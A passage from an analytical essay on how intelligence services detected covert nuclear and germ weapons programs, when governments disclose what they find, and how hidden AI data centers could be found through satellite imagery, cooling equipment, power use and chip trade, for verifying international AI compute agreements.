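| North Korea's enrichment | Foreign purchases in the late 1990s, a plant around 2009 | By 2002, but not the plant | 2002 for the accusation, 2010 for the plant | Purchases, then a tour for American visitors |
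| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | By spring 2007 | Late 2007, after Israel bombed it | Israeli intelligence |
| Libya's centrifuge program | Mid-1990s | By 2003 | December 2003 | Spying on A. Q. Khan's supply network |

Overhead photographs provided most of the evidence only in China's case. India and North Korea supplied the final proof themselves. American officials learned of the Syrian reactor from the Israelis, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*. The article describes a three-year study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board concluded in 2014 that the abilities needed to find undeclared facilities are "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist". It expected satellite photographs to be of limited use in future, and suggested watching for scientists and engineers who talk, email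 or search online about nuclear technology.

Intelligence services can learn about a secret weapons program through its supplier, as they did with Libya. Khan's network sold to several customers, so a service that infiltrated it could learn about all of them. But British and American intelligence had watched Khan since early in his career and still underestimated the progress of Pakistan's own program.

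Timing mattered most in Israel's case. In a passage reproduced in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, the historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr argue that if Washington had discovered Dimona a year or two earlier, it might have pressed France and Norway to stop supplying the project while it was still fragile. This is speculative, but by late 1960 Israel had been digging and building for at least two years. Other services did worse. As late as 1985, West German intelligence told a minister it had not yet found proof that Israel had operational nuclear weapons.

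### How the Soviet Union hid its nuclear complex

Some of these programs went unnoticed because nobody was looking hard. The United States watched the Soviet nuclear program closely, but the Soviet government knew this and practiced denial and deception, as Bukharin describes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*.

Most of the effort went into denial, which means hiding real signs. The Soviet Union built its most sensitive nuclear plants in ten closed cities, deep in forests and far from its borders, and left them off the maps. Double fences surrounded each city, and until 1957 residents could not freely leave even for a day. The KGB sent prisoners to build the sites only if they had years left to serve, and afterwards moved them to remote camps in the north. Officials sent warhead production figures by courier. Most other messages went by landline or microwave link, which were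 harder for American listening stations to intercept than short-wave radio.

Secrecy even determined the site of the first plutonium plant. Cooling towers for its reactors would have given off great clouds of steam, especially in winter, so Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, wanted to build beside a lake and do without towers. Others objected that enemy pilots could use the lake as a landmark. Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape, and he got his way.

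The program also used deception. Workers referred to uranium as lead, tar or phosphorus, and the names changed from time to time and differed between plants. The KGB helped the plants invent cover stories about their work.

German and Austrian scientists who worked on the Soviet project after the war were harder to control because most of them would eventually go home. Moscow kept the Germans away from direct weapons work and made the scientists wait two years before leaving so that their knowledge would be out of date. They still gave the West much of its first information about the project.

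All this failed to hide the big plants. By 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every site that made bomb material, along with the main warhead laboratory and several warhead factories. It had also learned a good deal about Soviet bomb designs from the fallout of tests in the atmosphere. After the two countries signed a treaty in 1963 to stop testing above ground, each had less fallout from which to learn about the other's weapons.

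The Soviet Union was much better at hiding what happened inside the buildings. American analysts could estimate how much electricity the Soviet enrichment plants used, but not their efficiency, so they remained very unsure how much bomb-grade uranium the plants produced. They also missed the Soviet move to centrifuges. In 1964 they judged that the Soviet Union was probably not using them to enrich significant amounts of uranium, partly because its older type of plant was so large. But a pilot centrifuge plant had started up in 1957, and an industrial one was fully operating by 1964.

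Soviet officials kept their use of centrifuges secret by not protesting when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet machines, went home and patented the design in the West. They considered the design stolen, but a protest would have revealed that they were using it. The West had no confirmation of the centrifuge plants for more than 30 years.

The Soviet case suggests that a large program under close watch can hide its methods and output much more easily than its existence. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016) describes a similar pattern in Iraq, South Africa and India. American officials knew that each country wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but not how far it had got. They first learned of India's 1998 nuclear tests from CNN.

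### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 state in 20 has a covert program, and an intelligence service flags 80 percent of the states that have one and 10 percent of those that don't. Most of the states flagged by this seemingly good service will be innocent.

Suppose 10 of the world's roughly 200 states have a secret weapons program. An intelligence service flags eight of them, but also flags 19 of the 190 states that have none. Only 8 of the 27 flagged states, or about 30 percent, have a program. False alarms outnumber correct detections because far more states have no program.

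| What changes | Guilty states flagged | Innocent states flagged | Share of flagged states that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| The service catches every real program | 10 | 19 | 34% |
| It wrongly flags only 5 percent of innocent states | 8 | 9.5 | 46% |
| It requires a second, independent sign that is equally reliable | 6.4 | 1.9 | 77% |
| 1 state in 4 has a program, instead of 1 in 20 | 40 | 15 | 73% |

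Catching more programs barely helps. Waiting for a second sign helps a lot, but the service then misses an average of 3.6 of the ten real programs instead of two. The second sign also has to be independent of the first. When several services received stories about mobile germ factories from the same Iraqi source, those stories amounted to only one sign.

The last row is closer to how services work, because they start with countries that have a dangerous enemy, a large reactor or a record of lying. If they search more widely, for instance by having software scan everyone's purchases and emails for suspicious patterns, a method that works well on a short list of suspects can produce mostly false alarms.

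The rates of 80 and 10 percent are invented, but American forecasters in the 1960s came close to them. In Miller's data, they identified 77 percent of the countries that sought the bomb and wrongly suspected 8 percent of the others. Their predictions that a country would seek it were right 84 percent of the time, because more than a third of their judgments concerned countries that did. If only 1 country in 20 had sought the bomb, the same skill would have made about a third of those predictions right. The comparison is rough because they were forecasting intentions, not searching for hidden plants.

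Officials may also be too ready to believe an alarm. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners how likely various statements about world affairs were to be true. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true only about 57 percent of the time. They were especially prone to believing false statements. These were quick survey answers, and a finished intelligence report goes through many more checks. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them too cautious. Overconfidence also seems to be correctable, since two minutes of training noticeably reduced it.

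### The programs missing from the record

All of these rates come from programs that outsiders know about. If a country ran a covert program, shut it down and told nobody, no study counts it as a miss. This makes intelligence services look better at detection than they are. The gap can also hide correct alarms, because if analysts suspected such a country, scholars would have marked their judgment as a false alarm.

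Secrecy about successes, on the other hand, makes services look less successful than they were. A service that finds a program may say nothing for decades to protect a source, and historians who can't see the file will record a late discovery or none. Journalists and official inquiries also pay more attention to failures, although archive studies like Bollfrass's partly correct for that.

Suppose historians know of 25 secret weapons programs, and foreign services are recorded as having found 20 of them in time, a rate of 80 percent. If another five programs were never discovered, the true rate is 20 out of 30, or 67 percent. If instead the services secretly found three of the five they seemed to miss, the true rate is 23 out of 25, or 92 percent. Historians cannot distinguish between these two possibilities using the published record.

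The record on Argentina could be biased either way. Argentina began building a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978. Only about a dozen people knew of the whole project, and the released American, British and West German assessments of the time don't mention it. Argentina announced the plant itself in November 1983. Without that announcement, it might still be missing from the list. But a CIA report from 1985 claims the agency had known about the plant since 1981. A former Argentine official recalls that an American nuclear attaché asked to visit after seeing satellite pictures, and that his hosts camouflaged everything, so he learned nothing. Both accounts could be true if American intelligence had found the building without learning what it was for. Documents that might settle this are still classified.

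The list of countries that have built nuclear weapons is probably close to complete, because most of them eventually test one or let it be known that they have one. South Africa, however, built a handful and took them apart before it told anyone in 1993. Small or abandoned projects are more likely to be missing from the list of known programs, and so are germ weapons programs, which need no test that the world can detect. The Soviet germ weapons program had dozens of facilities and still stayed largely hidden until an insider defected. A program a hundredth of its size would have been far easier to hide.

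## When states reveal what they know, and when they are believed

An intelligence service can find and correctly understand a covert program and still do nothing to stop it. Its government has to decide whether to tell anyone, and staying silent is often safer.

### What a government weighs

A government that has learned another state's secret has at least five reasons to keep it:

- Disclosure can cost it the source. In 1977 Moscow reported a suspected nuclear test site in South Africa without saying how it knew. An American intelligence official then told the press that Soviet satellites seemed to have new high-resolution cameras from the Carl Zeiss works in Jena, according to Papers Past's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*.
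- It can wreck negotiations. Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's evidence private because they valued Gorbachev's cooperation.
- It can force the government to act. American laws passed from 1976 on raise the possibility of sanctions against countries that seek nuclear weapons, so publishing evidence may oblige Washington to punish a country it would rather leave alone.
- It can embarrass a friend, as it would have done with Israel.
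- It can spoil a secret that the government wants to use itself, such as the design of a bomb.

A government may have to weigh several considerations at once when deciding whether to disclose what it knows. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic. Similar flashes had accompanied nuclear tests in more than 40 earlier cases. While officials still assumed that this one came from a nuclear test, probably by South Africa, the White House circulated a paper on how to respond. According to *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006), the paper covered how publicity would affect American diplomacy in Africa and several nuclear negotiations with South Africa.

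### Why Washington hid other countries' programs

The United States led the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, yet it sometimes concealed what it knew about other countries' programs. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue that it did this to protect the rule against new nuclear states. Exposing a violator can frighten its neighbors into seeking a bomb too, and it can teach other governments that cheating is common and has few consequences. They call these the threat mechanism and the pessimism mechanism.

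In the model, an enforcer state sees that state A is cheating, but state B cannot. If exposure would make A stop, the enforcer exposes A, and B has no reason to react. If A would keep cheating anyway and B would respond by cheating too, the enforcer keeps quiet, because it prefers one hidden violator to two.

Carnegie and Carson tested the model on 13 covert nuclear programs active after the late 1960s. They used declassified documents to judge whether American officials expected each country to give way and whether those officials feared that others would follow its example.

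| | Officials expected the country to give way | Officials expected it to carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Algeria, Libya | Argentina, Brazil |
| High risk that others would follow | Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

By their coding, the United States concealed only the five programs in the bottom right cell, exactly as the model predicts.

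The American documents on Israel are the most explicit about why a government would keep another state's weapons secret. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a bomb and would not give it up. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials feared that disclosure would lead Arab states to ask for Soviet nuclear protection and countries elsewhere to refuse to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding to keep the arsenal secret. The New York Times reported the arsenal's existence the next year, but neither government confirmed it.

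Carnegie and Carson's argument fits all 13 of their cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They count privately telling one other government as publicity, so not all eight programs that Washington "publicized" ended in public accusations. They also concede that Washington had more than one good reason to protect Pakistan. Iraq before 1990 is a questionable example of concealment because American agencies had badly underestimated its program. Friendship alone is a poor explanation for the five cases in which Washington stayed silent, because Washington shared what it knew about South Korea and Taiwan, which were also close partners.

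If the argument is even partly right, the state that knows most about covert programs will sometimes be the least willing to expose them. A rival that cares less about protecting the rule, or about the violator's neighbors, may be more willing to do so.

### The disclosure dilemma

Other governments want to disclose a violation but fear revealing how they learned of it. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that an international body can help if it is able to study intelligence, act on it and keep it secret. The informed state can then get the violation investigated without publishing its satellite pictures or naming its agents.

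Their evidence is new data on intelligence that states gave the IAEA and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency got better at protecting secrets, states shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is easier to attribute to better protection than the fall in suspected facilities is, because the agency also gained wider inspection rights after 1991 and the end of the Cold War removed some countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

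*The Disclosure Dilemma* acknowledges that under this arrangement, states with good intelligence gain quiet influence over whom the agency investigates, and everyone else sees less of the evidence. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) considers intelligence sharing risky for both the services and the inspectors, but critical to verifying arms control agreements.

Both risks appeared in 2012, when someone leaked to the Associated Press a graph that supposedly came from Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion. Physicists soon pointed out that its numbers were inconsistent. The Carnegie Endowment warned that the IAEA would lose technical and political credibility if it failed to check such outside material rigorously. A service whose material appears in a newspaper will also hesitate to send more.

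### Two secrets that Moscow discovered

The Soviet Union penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, and copied it without exposing it. In the fall of 1941, an agent in London passed on a British finding that a uranium bomb was feasible. The next year, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on it in secret.

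In 1944 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, arrived at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the laboratory, was passing on information independently, so Moscow could check one account against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians generally think spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

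Moscow had strong reasons to keep quiet about the American atomic bomb project. Exposing it would have alerted Germany, strained a wartime alliance on which the Soviet Union depended, and prompted a search for Soviet agents. It would also have endangered Moscow's access to a bomb design it badly wanted. No treaty forbade the bomb, and no outside power could have made the United States stop building it.

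On August 6, 1977, a Soviet representative delivered a message to President Carter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. A Soviet satellite had photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's part of the Kalahari Desert, where workers had drilled two shafts, each 750 feet deep. Brezhnev asked for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023).

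Moscow also warned Britain, France and West Germany. The Soviet news agency TASS then made the charge public and accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa, according to the State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977).

American officials wanted to judge Moscow's claim for themselves, and a draft reply, published by the National Security Archive, asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout. An American satellite soon confirmed the activity. On August 13, State Department official Farley (1977) advised in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* that the Soviets were probably right and that Washington should demand an inspection within days. He wanted France to take part because it was the main supplier of South Africa's nuclear power program, and he suggested adding a country such as Canada, whose lack of a commercial stake would make the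 findings more credible. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation.

Washington gave way on the inspection within a week. On August 19 the State Department told its ambassador to accept South Africa's word for the time being, because pressing harder might make the government harden its position (*Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts*, 1977). The South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) told its embassies in a cable that there would be no nuclear explosive testing of any kind in the country.

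No test followed. Exposure probably achieved less than this suggests, because South African officials later said they had planned only a trial run without bomb-grade uranium, of which they did not yet have enough. South Africa had also only promised to stop. Eight months later, American agencies admitted in *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* (National Security Archive) that they were "still far from certain what the South Africans are up to". In August 1977 they had judged that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it, and South Africa went on to build six in the 1980s.

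The Soviet Union had more reason to expose South Africa's nuclear program in 1977 than the American one in 1945, and less to lose. By 1977 it had thousands of warheads and nothing to learn from South Africa. Speaking risked revealing a little about a satellite, whereas in 1945 it would have risked exposing Fuchs. South Africa's white minority government was an enemy of movements that Moscow backed, and an embarrassment to the West. The governments that Moscow warned could check the claim with their own or their allies' satellites, and South Africa relied on those governments for nuclear equipment.

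The South African case may be the best support for the idea that a rival will expose what a friend would cover up. The Telegraph's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that the Americans appear to have had similar pictures but told Britain nothing until after Brezhnev wrote. The case supports the idea only if American analysts had recognized the site, and Sokolski lists it among the things that American intelligence missed. Both accounts could be true if a satellite had photographed the shafts and no one had noticed them.

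### Why people discount a rival's accusation

A rival often gains from an accusation whether or not it is true, so the accusation alone should be treated as weak evidence. Suppose other governments think there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a covert program. Suppose also that its rival would accuse it 60 percent of the time if the program existed and 30 percent if it didn't. Because the accusation is twice as likely if the program exists, it should raise the other governments' estimate only to about 18 percent.

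If the rival also gives coordinates, other states can check the site themselves. If such a check finds supporting signs at 80 percent of real sites and 10 percent of innocent ones, a positive result raises their belief that the program is real from 18 to 64 percent. An accusation from the suspect's friend can raise belief as much without any check. If the friend would make the accusation 20 percent of the time when the program was real and 1 percent of the time when it wasn't, belief would rise from 10 to 69 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why evidence against Iran carried more weight when some of it came from China.

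A state's accusation is more believable when it is backed by inspectors, who have less to gain from the answer, or by commercial satellite pictures, which people outside government can examine. A record of being right also helps, because it leads an audience to expect fewer false charges from the accuser. Three recent accusations tested how much each of these adds to an accuser's credibility.

### Russia's charge about laboratories in Ukraine

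In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of developing germ weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had openly helped pay for the laboratories, under a program that grew out of efforts to secure dangerous materials left over from Soviet weapons work. Russia published documents as proof, but outside biologists who read them found ordinary public health research. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine.

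Russia then used the formal procedures of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's members met to discuss its complaint, but the meeting ended in September 2022 without agreement. On November 2 Russia asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

This was a reasonable outcome for an accusation with no good evidence behind it. Russia had an obvious motive, and the documents it offered for checking counted against its claim. But the convention has no inspectors who could have visited the laboratories and settled the matter, and the abstentions suggest that many governments preferred not to take sides. An accurate accusation about a biological weapons program could meet the same response.

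### The warnings before the invasion

The United States also made accusations that winter, and they turned out to be true. In December 2021 American officials said that Russia was planning an offensive against Ukraine with as many as 175,000 troops, and released satellite photographs of the buildup. Commercial satellite images showed the same camps and vehicles, so few governments disputed that the troops were there.

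French and German officials disputed what the Russian troops were for. They doubted that Russia would attempt a full invasion, partly because it would cost so much. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, conceded in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. Reporters were also skeptical. When the State Department said in early February that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext, one asked for evidence and brought up Iraq. The department's spokesman would not release any evidence, citing the need to protect sources.

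Outsiders could count tanks in a photograph, but Washington could not reveal the sources of its evidence about Russian intentions. The warnings did not stop Russia from invading on February 24, but they probably made it harder for Russia to invent a convincing pretext and helped allies respond quickly once the war began. They also restored some of the credibility that the United States had lost over Iraq.

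### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear explosive test on June 22, 2020. He said China had tried to muffle the seismic signal, which a state can do by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. China denied the charge.

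The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network of sensors for a treaty that has never taken effect, could check part of the claim. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Later in February, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that day, a detail outsiders could look up.

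Floyd then confirmed that the station had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart. He said the data were not enough to establish their cause. The network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these signals were far below that level.

The public evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes the American charge. A small muffled test could leave a signal this weak, but so could something harmless. Washington may have better evidence that it has not released. It also had a motive to accuse China, because in October 2025 President Trump had announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. International inspectors could look for radioactive traces at the site if the treaty were in force, but neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Washington made the charge public more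 than five years after the event.

### How private analysts changed the choice

Governments no longer decide alone whether the public sees satellite pictures of weapons sites. In 2021 private researchers found three missile fields under construction in northern China with room for 320 silos, more than twice as many as Russia had in operation. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, had earlier traced a Chinese state television clip to a missile training area, where inflatable domes covered the silos being built. The domes were meant partly to hide the work from satellites, but they were so distinctive that Korda and others could search for them elsewhere.

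US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, soon used Twitter to all but confirm the discovery. Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg, writing in Good Authority that year, thought the command had probably known about the silos long before. They suggest that the US government may have stayed silent to protect its sources, or to avoid domestic pressure for a tougher line on China. Once private analysts had published, the military could confirm the silos without revealing anything about its own satellites.

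Commercial satellite images therefore weaken two of the reasons governments stay silent. A government doesn't risk a secret source by confirming what anyone can see in images they can buy, and it cannot avoid public pressure by saying nothing. The images also make its claims easier to believe, since researchers elsewhere can order a picture of the same place and check. Korda reports that several companies now sell images with a resolution of 25 centimeters, and that others can photograph the whole globe every day at 50 centimeters. Satellite radar can reveal that heavy vehicles have disturbed a road, even at night or through cloud.

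This mostly helps with things that are large and outdoors. Pictures of the silos did not show how many would hold missiles, and some analysts suspected that China would play a shell game, moving a smaller number of missiles among them. China may even have wanted foreigners to see the construction. Korda warns that poorly trained analysts can spread false claims, and that forged and manipulated pictures make the work harder. Private groups can publish without government approval, and their false alarms can spread as quickly as real discoveries.

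Publicity did not stop construction either. By the end of 2025 the Pentagon thought China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the silos. No treaty forbade the silos, and foreign governments offered China nothing in return for leaving them empty.

### Knowledge without action

Sokolski found that inaction on nuclear proliferation is rarely due to a lack of timely intelligence. The finding came from a two-year project with more than 50 current and former officials and scholars. Historians wrote accounts of eight cases, and people who had worked on those cases criticized the drafts.

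The contrast between cases supports him. In the late 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons work almost as soon as it saw signs of it. Congress had recently caught the State Department wrongly denying that India had used American heavy water to make its first bomb, and the White House did not want a similar embarrassment over South Korea. American intelligence also understood Pakistan's progress well, but officials were reluctant to act because they had other priorities. Better information therefore does not explain why the United States acted against South Korea and Taiwan but held back with Pakistan.

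Sokolski's account of Israel is less well supported. He writes that American agencies had considerable evidence that Israelis had stolen weapons-grade uranium from a plant in Pennsylvania and tested a nuclear device. The alleged test is presumably the flash a satellite recorded in 1979. A presidential panel thought the most likely cause was an object hitting the satellite, but other government experts disagreed, and Richelson says the agencies never settled the question. Officials who did nothing about the flash were therefore not necessarily ignoring proof.

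The choice of cases also favors Sokolski's conclusion, because a study of how officials used intelligence has to look mainly at programs they had intelligence about. Western governments could not have acted on Biopreparat in the mid-1970s, or on most of Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, because their services had not found them. Sokolski notes that American intelligence also missed the early construction of Syria's reactor. His finding is convincing for nuclear programs that outsiders had already noticed, but it does not show that missed programs are rare.

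When a state discovers a weapons program late, its failure to stop the program can also look like a lack of will. Sokolski reports that once the programs in North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan were fully under way, officials decided, rightly or wrongly, that they had no strong way to stop them. They might have had some stronger options earlier, as the late discovery of Israel's Dimona reactor suggests. President Kennedy tried to block the project, but by 1969 Kissinger thought it politically impossible for any Israeli prime minister to give up the bomb.

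## Finding a hidden AI data center

Intelligence services have usually found it easier to spot a reactor or a missile field than to work out what its owners intended. In AI, the closest equivalent to spotting such a facility is finding a large computing site that another state is keeping secret. No treaty requires states to declare these sites.

Training a frontier AI system takes many thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often state a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the standard. They add up the 8-bit calculations that all the chips could perform per second at their peak, then divide by the figure for one H100:

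H100-equivalents = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this measure but cautions that it leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would therefore have the capacity of roughly 1.2 million H100s.

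### What a large site reveals

Construction is often the earliest sign. Free satellite pictures are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, so outsiders can estimate when a site will open. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared pictures of a site in the United Arab Emirates and the original Colossus site in Memphis with what companies had announced, and found that the announcements did not always match the construction. A big new building is probably a warehouse if only trucks and loading areas surround it.

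Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which large sites usually remove with machinery on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate the computing inside from the number and size of the cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. The method fails if analysts misidentify the equipment. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

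A large site also needs a lot of power. Satellites can photograph its substation and rows of backup generators, although in China a substation is often inside a building. Electricity records would show that demand stays high day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Power use can show that a site is big, but not that it does AI work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have the same steady demand. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts.

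Chip purchases point more directly to AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Sales records can reveal how many chips a buyer has and what kind they are, but often not where they are. Outsiders can sometimes tell when chips have been diverted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, though mismatched trade figures cannot prove it.

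The people involved are the remaining sign of a hidden data center, and the only sign likely to reveal what it is for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for a service to notice unusual hiring. A sudden halt in publishing, the clue that alerted Flerov in 1942, would be weaker evidence in AI because companies already keep much of their research private.

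Specialists disagree about how much a rival can learn from these signs. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that it is hard to determine the number, type or power use of chips from satellite images. FAS accepts that the images cannot show chips through a roof, but considers them good enough to check construction and broadly estimate capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. The paper says that national intelligence may be able to operate without the other state's consent, but that its effectiveness is unclear. A rival can't count on whistleblowers either, because whether one comes forward depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

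### How private researchers map data centers

Epoch AI's public map shows what a small group can find without secret sources. The map began with 13 large American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of that capacity. The estimate for December 3, 2026, was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total precisely.

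The researchers first look for a lead in company announcements, news stories, social media or their own earlier work. They then find the building in satellite images and look for cooling equipment, generators and a substation. Construction permits can add the address, the owner and the number of generators. Finally, they estimate the power available to the computers, then estimate the computing capacity based on the chips the owner was probably buying at the time.

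One search began when the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. The researchers knew that some were in Madison County, so they scanned pictures of the county and spotted a large area of freshly cleared land and buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI's team also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while searching for a Meta data center in Ohio.

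Most of the unmapped half of the world's capacity is not hidden. Epoch AI has concentrated on large sites, most of them in the United States and opened since 2024. It says many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold significant capacity. An intelligence service with its own satellites, intercepts and agents should be able to find more.

The map is much weaker evidence about a site that a government wants to keep secret. Companies announce many data centers to attract customers and investors, and local governments publish permits, but a covert program would provide neither announcements nor public permits. Outsiders can measure a large Chinese site from a distance, as Epoch AI did at Horinger, but that estimate relied partly on company disclosures.

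### How detection falls off with size

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing for the Existential Risk Observatory, asked how small a data center must be to escape each detection method. They assume an agreement under which states declare most of their chips and outsiders search for the rest. A rival acting alone would have fewer tools. It can photograph a site from space, but it would need permission to fly aircraft overhead, and the utility holds the electricity records.

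The table gives their estimates for sites that nobody is deliberately hiding.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centers worldwide that use at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

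They conclude that satellites can still find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection gets much harder below that size because the cooling equipment is less distinctive. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about five to ten megawatts, and they usually serve big buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square meters, so a cluster of towers looks odd beside it. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like a supermarket's, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container.

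The figure of 10,000 is based on a single open analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Joshua Clymer, an AI researcher, built a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite pictures. It recognized every data center above ten megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, and the largest drew 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country. Intelligence services may well be able to find smaller sites by combining satellite pictures with other intelligence.

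There are also exceptions above the threshold. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. A search based on cooling equipment can therefore miss a large site even when nobody is trying to conceal it, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state trying to conceal a data center could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They say the effect of concealment is uncertain and needs more study. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) argues that the seabed is a comparatively unlikely hiding place, because outsiders would have a good chance of noticing the construction and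 maintenance.

Whether a site of that size could be dangerous depends on what its owners do with it, but treaty proposals suggest where to set a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training any AI system with more than a set number of calculations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Assuming chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the lowest limit in about a day and a half and the highest in four years. A site with 100,000 would pass the highest in about five months. A state could therefore exceed even the highest of these limits at a site that outsiders might miss.

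A project that needs only a fixed amount of computing is becoming harder to detect because chips are becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in computing per watt. If that continues, a ten-megawatt site will hold about four times as much computing capacity in three years, so searches that miss sites below ten megawatts will miss bigger projects. But a project that has to match the largest known sites is becoming easier to detect, because the computing capacity of the world's largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than chip efficiency is improving.

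Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers can increasingly spread one training run across distant sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100 chips each would equal one site with 100,000, but each small site would draw only about six megawatts, the amount used by 5,500 American homes.

### Counting the chips

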